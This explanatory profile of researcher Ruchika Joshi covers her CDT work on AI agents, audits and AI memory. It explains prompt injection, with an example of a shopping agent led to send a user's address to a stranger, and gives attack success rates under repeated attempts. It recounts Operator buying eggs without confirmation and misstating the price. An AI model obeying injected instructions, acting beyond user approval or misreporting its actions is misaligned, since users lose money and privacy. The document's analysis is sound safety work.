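# Ruchika Joshi: career and AI governance work at the Center for Democracy and Technology

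## Who is Ruchika Joshi, and how did she come to work on AI governance at CDT?

Ruchika Joshi is a technology policy researcher who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company practices and oversight that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Her published work comes mainly from her time as a fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, where she has written about AI agents, AI systems that remember their users, and AI that imitates human behavior. Her earliest recorded jobs, before she moved into AI policy, were on data and technology projects in Asia and Africa, and she still attributes her interest in AI to what she saw there.

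An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks for a user, often by operating websites, software or other tools. In *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, Joshi (2025) uses air travel to contrast agents with chatbots. A chatbot might suggest routes to a destination, while an agent finds the cheapest flight, books it, fills in the traveller's passport information and emails the boarding pass. She concedes that the term's boundaries are still fuzzy.

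CDT, founded in 1994, works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology policy. It has a second office in Brussels, according to its own description in Miranda Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), a guide to auditing AI to which Joshi contributed. In 2023 CDT launched its AI Governance Lab, a team that develops technically informed advice on governing AI. The Lab has published a report on AI assurance (checking that AI works as intended) with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It has also pressed developers to disclose more about how they train models to be safe. Bogen is the Lab's founding director, and its advisory committee of outside experts includes Deb Raji of the Mozilla Foundation and Dave Willner of Stanford.

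### From public services to AI policy

The outline of Joshi's career comes from a short profile by the Siegel Family Endowment, *Ruchika Joshi*, and an interview with the same foundation, *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology*. Siegel funds research on technology and society, and Joshi was one of its fellows, so both accounts are friendly and rest largely on what she said about herself. Neither gives dates for the positions she held. The interview is also undated, but it is probably from 2025 because it covers much the same questions about agents as her April 2025 article.

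Joshi told Siegel Family Endowment that she came to AI through civic technology (software and data systems for public services) in what she calls the majority world, the poorer regions where most people live. She was a technical programme manager on health, education and employment projects. She managed teams that advised national governments, businesses and multilateral bodies across Asia and Africa on using data and technology.

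She singles out one project from these years, which aimed to use machine learning, techniques by which software finds patterns in data, to help governments distribute public services better among 250 million poor people. She says the thought of technology having so large an effect "blew my mind". The 250 million figure is the population the project was meant to serve, not the number of people who received better services. Joshi describes only the project's aim, and neither she nor Siegel names the governments or says whether any of them used the results.

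After the programme work, Joshi held two posts as chief of staff, running strategy and operations for the chief executives of a global development consulting firm and an AI startup that automated survey research. Siegel places her work in Asia and Africa before these posts but does not say which post came first.

Joshi also took a master's degree at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government and public policy. According to Siegel Family Endowment, her research there included accountability for AI safety, incentive-based regulation, and human oversight of AI systems. Incentive-based regulation usually means steering companies by what they stand to gain or lose, rather than prescribing each step. Joshi returned to human oversight in her later writing on how much say users should keep over an agent's actions.

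Siegel writes that Joshi also "worked with" three other institutions on AI governance and online safety before CDT. The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs is a research centre at the Kennedy School that studies security, science and technology policy. Ofcom is Britain's communications regulator, and its remit covers post, broadcasting, radio spectrum and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, online services (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee is made up of members of the UK Parliament who scrutinise government policy in those fields. "Worked with" could equally describe a staff job, a placement or a student project, so it isn't evidence of three periods of employment.

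In a staff profile in CDT's May 2025 newsletter, *What Can AI Do For You?* (2025), Joshi said that she had worked on data, technology and society for about eight years and had concentrated on AI safety and governance for the most recent three. That puts her entry into the field around 2017 and her move to AI governance around 2022. Judging by their subjects, the Harvard research and the work with the British bodies probably belong to the later period. It is less clear how the chief of staff posts and the degree fit together, because the startup job could have come before or after her move to AI governance.

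Siegel and CDT do not name her undergraduate degree or university, the consulting firm, the startup, or the employer for whom she ran the projects in Asia and Africa. They also do not give the year of her master's degree.

### Why she made the move

Joshi says she came away from the civic technology projects convinced that data and software could widen people's opportunities. But she told Siegel Family Endowment she also learned that better technology does not by itself lead to better outcomes, especially for vulnerable groups. She says achieving those outcomes takes deliberate, "values-driven" work, and she presents her career in AI governance as a continuation of that work.

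The gap might open in a project like the one for 250 million people. A model could rank households by need accurately, but the ranking wouldn't help a family if the local office had no staff to act on it, or if the family had good reason to avoid the office. A more accurate model would fix neither problem. This example matches the kinds of obstacle Joshi asks researchers to look at, though it is not hers.

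When Siegel asked what other researchers should investigate, Joshi suggested implementation, the day-to-day work of turning a good idea into something that works in a particular institution. In her view, this gets much less attention than technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), robustness, fairness, accuracy and bias. She thinks the technical work already attracts "the right focus and resources", partly because AI companies face pressure from regulators and fear for their reputations.

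One of the questions she raises is how people can adapt measures of fairness, accuracy and bias to places where demographic data is incomplete or politically sensitive. A common fairness test compares a system's error rates across groups to see, for example, whether a benefits model misses poor families from one ethnic group more often than from another. The test requires a record of who belongs to which group. Some governments have never collected that record, and in some countries the people on it would have reason to fear it. Without it, evaluators must find a substitute for the test or do without one.

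Joshi also asks which governance structures help public bodies with few resources adopt AI responsibly. She wants to know how participatory design, in which the people a system affects help shape it, can work at scale when those people have little internet access or distrust the institution consulting them. She also asks what gets lost when a method moves from one operational or cultural setting to another.

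The first half of her argument is weaker, because people disagree about whether technical safety problems get the right amount of money and attention, and she gives no figures. But the case for studying implementation doesn't depend on it. Even if alignment research were badly short of funds, a fairness test would still be of little use in a poorly staffed ministry where nobody can run it, and finding that out takes research of its own.

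The move to Washington has also left a tension in her work, which she says feels split at times between conversations about the most advanced AI agents and the fact that millions of people lack basic technology and digital literacy. She wants to connect the two and give the people these technologies affect most a say in shaping them. In her writing on agents, she deals mainly with the advanced systems, drawing her examples from American AI companies' products and directing her questions to developers.

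### The fellowship at CDT

Joshi was a research fellow in Siegel's 2024–2025 cohort, hosted by CDT's AI Governance Lab. CDT calls her an AI Governance Fellow. Siegel and CDT do not publish her start date, but her name is on a CDT report from January 2025, so she presumably arrived during 2024. Siegel Family Endowment's *Jordan Gasior-Kavishe* records that the Lab hosted another Siegel fellow in the following cohort, which suggests that the foundation has a continuing arrangement with the Lab.

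Joshi told Siegel that she had helped develop best practices for auditing AI systems and had worked directly with enterprises to set up processes for governing their own AI. By the time of the interview, she had turned to how developers can build and deploy agents responsibly. Her work with enterprises is the hardest of the three to assess from outside, because she names no companies and describes no results, but it fits her view of implementation. A company that has adopted AI principles still has to decide who signs off on a new system, what tests come first and who deals with complaints. These are the kind of granular details she thinks researchers neglect.

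The auditing work produced a public framework, *Assessing AI*, written by Bogen. Its title page credits Joshi as one of five contributors, with Chinmay Deshpande, Evani Radiya-Dixit, Amy Winecoff and Kevin Bankston. It doesn't specify what each of them did, so the size of Joshi's contribution is unknown.

### What *Assessing AI* proposes

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a question, risk or requirement. The trouble, Bogen argues, is that people use "audit" interchangeably with impact assessment, evaluation, assurance and red teaming, and so talk past each other about what any of these exercises should achieve. Her remedy is to settle the goal before choosing the method. She sorts the goals into four groups:

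- **Inform:** learn what a system is like and what risks it carries.
- **Evaluate:** judge whether a system, its safeguards or an organisation's practices are adequate.
- **Communicate:** make a system and its effects understandable to the people with a stake in it.
- **Change:** give companies and other actors a reason to behave differently.

Red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find harmful outputs or weaknesses, shows why the order matters. To discover harms that nobody foresaw, Bogen wants a broad and varied group of testers who are free to use the system in realistic ways. A few specialists with a precise definition of failure and a fixed protocol may be better for testing whether a particular safeguard holds. A company that runs one kind of exercise but draws conclusions suited to the other will overestimate what it has learned.

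Bogen then places assessments along two dimensions. One is the scope of inquiry, which runs from broad to narrow in four steps: exploratory, structured, focused and specific. For a program that screens job applicants, an exploratory assessment would be an open-ended look at what harm the program might do, and to whom. A structured one would cover an established list of possible harms. A focused one might use several methods to test whether the program disadvantages disabled applicants. A specific one would calculate one number, such as the gap in selection rates between two groups, and compare it with a preset limit.

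Each step down this scale makes a finding harder to dispute but narrows the range of harms it covers. A number on the wrong side of a limit can trigger a legal duty or keep a product off the market, but it doesn't account for other harms. Bogen therefore warns practitioners and policymakers against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry.

The other dimension is independence, which depends on how much the company controls which systems an assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public. At the low end, a company examines itself. It has full access to its systems and can catch problems early, and the resulting paperwork may help a later investigator. In the middle, a credible outsider with little stake in the result verifies the company's claims. At the high end, outsiders choose their own questions and publish their findings without constraint. Bogen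 considers this last kind necessary to reveal relevant risks and create enough outside pressure to get them fixed.

The two dimensions vary more or less separately, so a company can run a very narrow test on itself and still learn something useful, while an independent group can conduct a wide exploration. Joshi's work with enterprises probably belongs nearest the low-independence end, since it helped companies govern themselves. Bogen does not treat low independence as a defect. She recommends that internal and external assessors share findings with each other. She also wants assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. They should decide what result would count as worrying before they run the test, so that they aren't tempted to see the result first and then find it acceptable.

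A well-designed audit can still change nothing. Bogen observes that nearly all the goals people set for assessment presume it will lead institutions to reduce the risks it detects, but people's assumptions about how that will happen differ dramatically. A developer may think of an audit as a voluntary way to manage business risk, while a civil rights group may want evidence that a regulator can use in enforcement. Joshi describes encountering the same gap between a sound method and a real improvement in her earlier work, though nothing on the title page connects Bogen's passage to her.

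### Talks and current position

There is little record of Joshi speaking in public. On 10 November 2025, CDT (2025) announced that she would speak a week later at a KnowledgeNet event in Washington, a local meeting of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy. The event, titled "Roots and Risks: Building Ethical AI From the Ground Up", was to take place at the law firm Wiley Rein and cover how to embed data ethics in AI governance. This advance notice is evidence of the invitation and the topic, but not of what she said.

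The evidence supports calling Joshi a CDT fellow up to January 2026, but her post as of December 2026 is uncertain. The latest dated evidence is CDT's January 2026 newsletter, where CDT announced her joint article with Bogen on AI memory for *MIT Technology Review* and called them both "CDT's". An unofficial copy of CDT's staff list includes her as AI Governance Fellow. The copy has a 2026 copyright line, but websites often update that year automatically. The list also includes Gasior-Kavishe, the Siegel fellow from the 2025–2026 cohort, so Joshi likely stayed on after her own fellowship year. Siegel Family Endowment cautions that its profiles show where fellows worked during the programme and may not match their present affiliations.

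## What does she say developers must answer about AI agents?

Joshi's main public statement on agents is her April 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, in which she argues that companies are releasing agents faster than they can explain what keeps those agents from harming people. Agents run on the same kind of model as chatbots and share their weaknesses, including bias, invented facts and brittle reasoning, but an agent may buy something or send an email before anyone checks its work.

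She puts six questions to developers:

- **Security:** How do they stop attackers from hacking agents, and users from hacking others with them?
- **Data:** What do agents know about their users, and when and with whom can they share it?
- **Control:** How much say do users have over what an agent does?
- **Infrastructure:** What shared technical or legal systems does governing agents require?
- **Human-like design:** How will developers limit the psychological, social and political risks of agents that seem human?
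- **Responsibility:** What do developers owe when an agent causes harm?

By late 2026, developers had improved most on security, although the best evidence came from one company. They had given partial answers on control and infrastructure, and very little on responsibility.

In May 2025 the AI Governance Lab followed the article with *AI Agents In Focus*, a brief by Joshi and her colleague Chinmay Deshpande. CDT presented it as a way to address the lack of precise language about agents, which makes policy for them hard to debate. The brief surveys the products companies are building, explains how agents work and discusses policy considerations on the same six subjects. Joshi told Siegel Family Endowment that she wanted to ground the term in actual products. She also described agents as working "with increasing autonomy", which makes being an agent a matter of degree.

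In most AI agent products, a language model works inside ordinary software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or access to a calendar. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. This repeats until the agent finishes or someone stops it. Several of Joshi's questions are as much about the software as the model: which tools it offers, what it stores and when it asks the user for permission.

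### How much do developers disclose?

In 2025, Joshi criticized AI developers partly for disclosing too little. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Joshi found some useful detail in them, but also vague, unsupported assurances about reducing risk. Other companies had published late or not at all. She told Siegel Family Endowment that outside researchers were working in an "information vacuum", and that without more transparency the rest of the policy debate could be speculative or misdirected.

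Researchers who catalogued agents at about the same time found a similar gap. The first AI Agent Index, a public database, covered 67 agents, and fewer than 20% of their developers disclosed a formal safety policy, according to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents*.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newest edition, covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour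 also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a company skipped a test, because Staufer and colleagues searched public material and did not test the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents offered substantive comments.

Information was missing for 66% of the safety entries on business agents and 44% of those on chat agents, while Claude Code had some information for all eight. Joshi's claim therefore holds well for the industry as a whole. Her criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic is different, because they were already among the most open developers and she was asking for proof that their safeguards worked. The two editions used different rules for selecting agents, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure improved.

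### Security and misuse

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, to make the system act against its user's or developer's wishes. A web page might contain invisible text telling a shopping agent to send the user's address to a stranger. The model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, so it can mistake the page's instructions for the user's. Joshi worries that the damage grows as agents gain access to private data, outside services and whole devices.

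Her main figure came from Anthropic, which reported blocking 88% of prompt injection attempts in tests of its experimental Computer Use agent. She pointed out that more than one attack in ten still succeeded, and doubted that this failure rate was acceptable in finance or healthcare. She asked which kinds of attack the company could reliably block, how its defences would keep up with attackers, and whether anyone could compare the number with other companies' results. Another of her concerns was deliberate misuse, in which a user directs the agent to attack someone else's systems.

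A 12% success rate is worse than it looks if attackers can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack independently succeeds 12% of the time. The chance that ten attacks all fail is 0.88^10, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72%.

Real attacks are not independent, because variants of the same trick tend to fail together. In February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had got through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that rate would have passed 99% by the thirtieth. Persistence still helped attackers a great deal, and even with safeguards on, they got through 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt.

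Later models did much better, at least in a browser. *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*, a commentary on the DEV Community site, gives May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8, in which attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with all of them. These tests used an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach in response to the defences. For an earlier model, Anthropic described an attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts at each test environment.

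Anthropic reported no successful browser attacks on Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

These are far better answers than Joshi had in 2025, though the tests differ too much to show a trend from 12% to zero. The browser result is also limited to Anthropic's own software and a fixed set of scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter online, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

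Joshi's question about comparing companies was much harder to answer, because a hospital choosing among four major developers could not have ranked them on injection risk from their safety documents. VentureBeat compared the documents available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic published injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and tested only known attacks. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on AgentDojo, a set of 97 test tasks.

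### Control, data and human-like design

Joshi acknowledges that an agent with too little supervision may do something harmful, but that there is little reason to use one that needs the user's approval at every step. She asks developers how they decide which actions need approval and how reliably their systems enforce those requirements. She also asks how they make sure an agent accurately reports what it plans to do and what it has done.

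Her example is Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. A user asked it to find the nearby grocery store with the cheapest eggs. Operator reportedly went ahead and bought a dozen for a total of $31, then misstated the price. OpenAI had said that Operator required user confirmation and automatically blocked high-risk tasks. The incident shows that a documented safeguard may fail in practice, even on a purchase, where users would most expect it to work, though one anecdote can't give a failure rate.

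By the end of 2025, developers had described their controls in more detail. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Some browser agents asked for approval before logins and payments, and some coding tools asked before they edited files or ran commands. But two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to step in once a task began, and four other agents ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. These findings help answer Joshi's question about where developers set the thresholds, but they don't measure how often an approval step fails, which was the problem in the eggs case.

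Joshi also wrote in 2025 that agents were "quick to break", a remark that is now out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Greater reliability removes some of the risk she described, but it makes control harder to design, because nobody can approve each step of a 30-hour job. Developers have to choose a few points where a person's judgment is worth the interruption.

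Joshi asks what data an agent keeps between sessions if the user deletes nothing, whether developers use it to infer traits such as political views, and what passes to other services. She also asks which human-like design features encourage emotional attachment and whether users know they are dealing with a machine. She returned to data and human-like design in later work. Disclosure to users was still poor at the end of 2025, when Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of identifying the agent as AI by default for 21 of the 30 products.

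### Telling agents apart from people

Some problems are too large for any one developer to fix. Joshi noted that when she wrote the article, there was no standard way to distinguish an agent's internet traffic from a person's. Without one, nobody can reliably trace what agents do, even when they overwhelm a website or help someone commit fraud. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) includes a case of automated fraud in which one person obtained more than $10 million in Spotify royalties by automating both the creation and the streaming of music. Improving a model's behavior would do little to stop a user who wants to commit such fraud.

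Joshi also asks whether a system of identifiers could work without undermining privacy, anonymity or free expression. If websites must identify which visitors are agents, they may start requiring everyone else to prove they are human.

The problem looks technically solvable. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent digitally signs every request it sends, and a website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. No other agent among the 30 did this. Seven published stable identifying details, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

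Companies also disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. If so, a website has no more right to know about the agent than about a secretary. The comparison weakens when a single company's software can make millions of visits a day.

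The US government began work on common standards in February 2026, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers voluntary guidelines, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent identity and security. This work has moved more slowly than the products. In August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government still had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies. NIST was working on design principles in late October, when Booth and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

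### Who is responsible for harm?

Most developers supply their agents "as-is", meaning they don't promise the product will work and try to make the user bear the loss if it doesn't. Joshi adds that some companies label an agent a research preview or prototype while including advanced capabilities in their expensive subscriptions. She suspects they want to earn what a finished product would while being held only as accountable as they would be for an experiment.

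She saw lawmakers retreating as well. The European Union had recently dropped its AI Liability Directive, which by her account would have let consumers sue over damage caused by the fault or omission of AI developers, providers or users. She asks when each company in the supply chain should accept responsibility, and what legal or public pressure should follow if they refuse. She also asks what duty of care developers would owe if they funded agents through advertising, as social media companies do. A hotel-booking agent funded by hotels would have an obvious conflict of interest.

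Joshi describes liability as undefined, which may be too strong. At a workshop summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, Sean Farrell of Microsoft said the law already has precedents for cases where responsibility doesn't clearly belong to one actor, and that the open question is how courts will apply them. A user who has lost money would still have to bring the test case.

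Participants at the workshop also doubted that rules should focus so heavily on developers and deployers, and argued for sharing responsibility more widely. Joshi accepts that others have a role but holds developers "ultimately responsible for the products they build". That position is easy to apply to Operator, since OpenAI made both the model and the product. It is harder to apply to Breeze, a business tool from HubSpot that Staufer and colleagues examined. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the surrounding software, and the customer sets up the agent. If the agent emailed the wrong price to a thousand people, the fault could lie with any of the three, and none of them can see everything the others did.

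This is the question with the least progress behind it. NIST's initiative deals with standards, protocols and research, and has no strand on liability.

### Should companies stop, or move faster?

Joshi mentions experts who have urged a halt to highly autonomous agents until society catches up. Mitchell and colleagues make a closely related proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They object above all to systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits, because such systems could override human control. They think semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

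Joshi replies only that market dynamics make a halt unlikely, which leaves open whether Mitchell and colleagues are right about the danger. Her forecast has held up so far. Staufer and colleagues placed browser agents and many deployed business agents at the upper levels of their autonomy scale, where the user mostly approves or just watches. But those products don't necessarily have the unlimited freedom to write code that Mitchell and colleagues oppose, so companies could still respect that narrower limit.

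The two positions overlap, since Joshi's questions about approval and override are largely about how to keep an agent semi-autonomous. They differ over what should happen when a developer has no good answer. Mitchell and colleagues would not build the riskiest systems. Joshi says developers must answer, but the weakest part of her case is that her article includes no penalty for releasing an agent without doing so.

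Others worry more about losing the benefits. R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* describes agents as already valuable assistants to cybersecurity analysts, and delay would deprive those analysts of help. Digital Watch Observatory's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) reports that Austin Mayron, the acting head of NIST's AI centre, presented voluntary standards at a February 2026 panel as a way to help industry adopt agents. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* recommends that policymakers gather evidence through testbeds and sandboxes (supervised trials) before writing prescriptive rules.

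Joshi could accept much of this, because she also prioritizes information. The difficulty is getting it from companies that would rather not provide it. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in their index that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require disclosure. Moving fast without safeguards could also hurt adoption. In *Agent Security RFI*, a reply to a US government request for information, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that if security frameworks don't mature, either excessive caution will stall adoption or adoption will continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a correction.

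Federal guidance remained voluntary in October 2026, including *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST's centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, issued that month with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA.

Joshi argued in 2025 that developers had a narrow window to build in safeguards before agents became widespread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports her timing. In 2025, 88% of surveyed organisations used AI, but their use of agents was still at an early stage. Agents have become much more useful since then, so companies have more reason to adopt them before the remaining questions are answered.

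## What does she argue about AI memory and human-like AI?

AI memory is information about a user that an AI system stores and uses in later conversations or tasks. For example, someone who has mentioned being vegetarian doesn't have to repeat it. In most products, the software around the language model saves notes about the user and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when the user makes a new request, without changing the model itself.

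In 2025, Joshi asked what agents keep between sessions. She and Bogen then wrote about the subject in *What AI "remembers" about you is privacy's next frontier*, which MIT Technology Review published on 28 January 2026. The AI Governance Lab had been working on it for some time, and *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) had described how developers personalise advanced AI systems. Joshi and Bogen don't distinguish their individual ideas in the 2026 article, so the argument belongs to both.

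### From a grocery list to an insurance offer

People now ask one assistant questions that they would once have taken to a doctor, a colleague or a friend. Bogen and Joshi say that most agents keep what they learn in a single unstructured store, which removes the boundaries between those parts of a person's life. When an agent connects to an outside app or another agent to do a task, it can send facts from the store along with the request. Those facts can then influence a decision unrelated to the conversation in which the user shared them.

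In Bogen and Joshi's example, a casual chat about food preferences for a grocery list later affects which health insurance options the user sees. This might happen if the user asks for low-sugar recipes and the assistant saves a note that they avoid sugar. Months later, when they ask an agent to compare insurance plans, it could send the note along with their other details, and an insurer's software could treat it as a sign of diabetes. This would involve no hacking, and the user would have no reason to suspect the grocery list. Bogen and Joshi present the example as something the design allows and don't report an actual case.

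The worry fits Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) applies to ChatGPT. Under this theory, moving information outside the setting where a person shared it violates privacy if it breaks that setting's norms. An insurer's use of someone's preference for low-sugar food can therefore be wrong even if that preference isn't secret.

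### What Bogen and Joshi want developers to do

Their first remedy is to structure memory systems so that each memory records its source, its date, the context in which the system created it, and limits on what the system may use it for. Developers would also need to trace when a memory has affected an agent's behaviour.

They want systems to distinguish specific memories, related memories and categories. Examples of specific memories are that a user likes chocolate and that they have asked about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. An example of a related memory is that the user avoids chocolate because they manage diabetes, which connects a preference to a medical reason. Health and work are categories.

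The distinction matters when the user asks an agent to order them a cake. An agent with only the specific memories might choose chocolate. A rule that blocked everything in the health category could cause the same mistake by hiding the reason for avoiding chocolate. A system that recorded the connection could tell the bakery "no chocolate" and leave out the diagnosis. It would also need to track which connections the user had stated, since someone who asks about GLP-1 drugs may want to lose weight or may be asking for a parent.

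For now, Bogen and Joshi prefer storing memories in structured databases to embedding them in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to shape the model's output. They accept that storing memories in weights might make answers more personal. But training spreads a fact across many numbers that also affect other outputs, so a developer can't easily find, restrict or erase it. In a database, the diabetes entry is a record. A developer can attach a date and a rule to it and delete it when the user asks, although deleting it won't remove a copy that another app has already received.

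The second remedy is to let users see, edit and delete what a system remembers, in a form they can understand. This depends on the first, because a system can't reliably show users memories it can't locate. But Bogen and Joshi put the main burden on providers, who they say should set protective defaults and clear rules about what their systems may remember and use. User controls alone wouldn't be enough in the grocery example, because a user could inspect the note about sugar, find it accurate and harmless, and keep it because they wouldn't see any link to insurance.

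Third, they want independent researchers to test these systems under realistic conditions, with memory switched on, and developers to provide the access and tools. A test on a new account would miss the insurance problem, which appears only after the system has stored many memories. In *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher describes a benchmark built on invented user profiles in which models leaked more private information as tasks accumulated. Independence matters because developers profit from demand for personalised products. In the newsletter that publicised the article, CDT also warned that advertising revenue gives companies a reason to maximise engagement and data collection.

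### What has ChatGPT been storing?

The Columbia Journalism Review reported that, in one study, a chatbot system had created 96% of the memories on its own, and that 28% contained information that European privacy law classes as sensitive. The study supports only the first figure.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their data under EU law. The histories contained 2,050 memories, from 65 of the users. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%. The search would have missed requests worded differently, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

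It is unlikely to be much higher. Zaman and Hoque ran a similar search on a larger group of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, allowing for misspellings and several languages. They detected no user request for 95.4% of the 7,051 memory updates ChatGPT had made.

The 28% refers to personal data, a broad legal category that includes even names. Only 7% of the memories, roughly 140, contained data from the law's more protected special categories, such as health or religion. Dash and colleagues also call the 28% "sensitive" at one point, which may be where the press account got the word. Both percentages are approximate because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled the memories, and its labels agreed with those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

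The 7% is still more troubling than the 96%. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user requested it, yet 54% of participants had at least one special-category memory. The 96% doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise, because the company disclosed in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

Some of the saved memories look like the first step in the grocery example. One participant asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that the user wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". Such guesses were a minority. GPT-4o compared the memories with users' full histories and rated 77% as things the user had said or close paraphrases, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. But an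 app that later receives the Nirvana note can't determine whether the user said it or ChatGPT inferred it, and a record of provenance would help.

Zaman and Hoque go further, claiming that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health information. They give examples of passing complaints that became lasting entries, such as a persistent dry cough. But their totals don't show this pattern. About 3.6% of both conversations and memories fell into their two highest risk levels, and symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory.

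Both studies are good evidence that AI systems store facts without users asking them to, which is where Bogen and Joshi's argument begins. But neither tracked whether a stored fact affected an insurance quote or any other decision, so they can't show how often these facts cause harm.

ChatGPT's memory has also changed since the researchers collected their data. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that builds memory from many past conversations without relying on explicit requests. Because automatic memory is now OpenAI's stated design, it would be unsurprising if a new study found that the system creates nearly all memories. The process also updates old facts, so a trip planned for July is later remembered as a trip taken in July. If it works as well for illnesses, ChatGPT should be less likely to remember a temporary cough as a permanent one.

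OpenAI offers part of the second remedy. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them and tell it which topics to bring up, but the summary gives only highlights of the stored information. A separate feature shows which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer and lets users edit or delete it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. This feature also partly provides the tracing Bogen and Joshi asked for.

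OpenAI says good memory should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. A system could score well on all three and still bring a medical detail into a conversation about work, unless the user had told it not to. Testing for that would need a different measure that rewards the system for leaving out a fact even when it is true and available.

### Would strict rules make AI less useful?

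In May 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published Daniel Castro's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, which makes the opposing case. Castro cites Bogen and Joshi's article as an example of broader anxiety about how much information digital systems hold, but he does not discuss their remedies.

Castro argues that AI memory can increase people's autonomy. People have limited time and attention, so a tool that remembers their needs helps them act on their choices. He expects today's fears to fade as earlier ones did. In the 2000s, campaigners called the radio tags in shop goods "spy chips", but the tags ended up in toll systems and hotel keycards. He also warns that European rules, including limits on the purposes for which companies may use data, have raised costs that large firms can absorb more easily than start-ups.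 He thinks regulation should target harmful outcomes rather than memory itself.

Castro is particularly sceptical of the "mosaic effect", the idea that harmless facts become revealing when combined. He accepts that this happens in some contexts but objects to treating all data as dangerous because of it. Bogen and Joshi's insurance example relies on a version of the mosaic effect, but their remedy is more selective than the one he attacks, since they want stricter limits for some kinds of memory than for others. Castro similarly calls for proportionality, with low-risk conveniences treated differently from sensitive decisions.

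Both sides also agree that users should be able to see when a system personalises its answers, and to change or delete what it stores. Both see a limit to asking users for permission. Castro says constant consent prompts make tools tiresome, while Bogen and Joshi worry that users will face choices too complicated to manage. Partly for that reason, they want providers to set good defaults.

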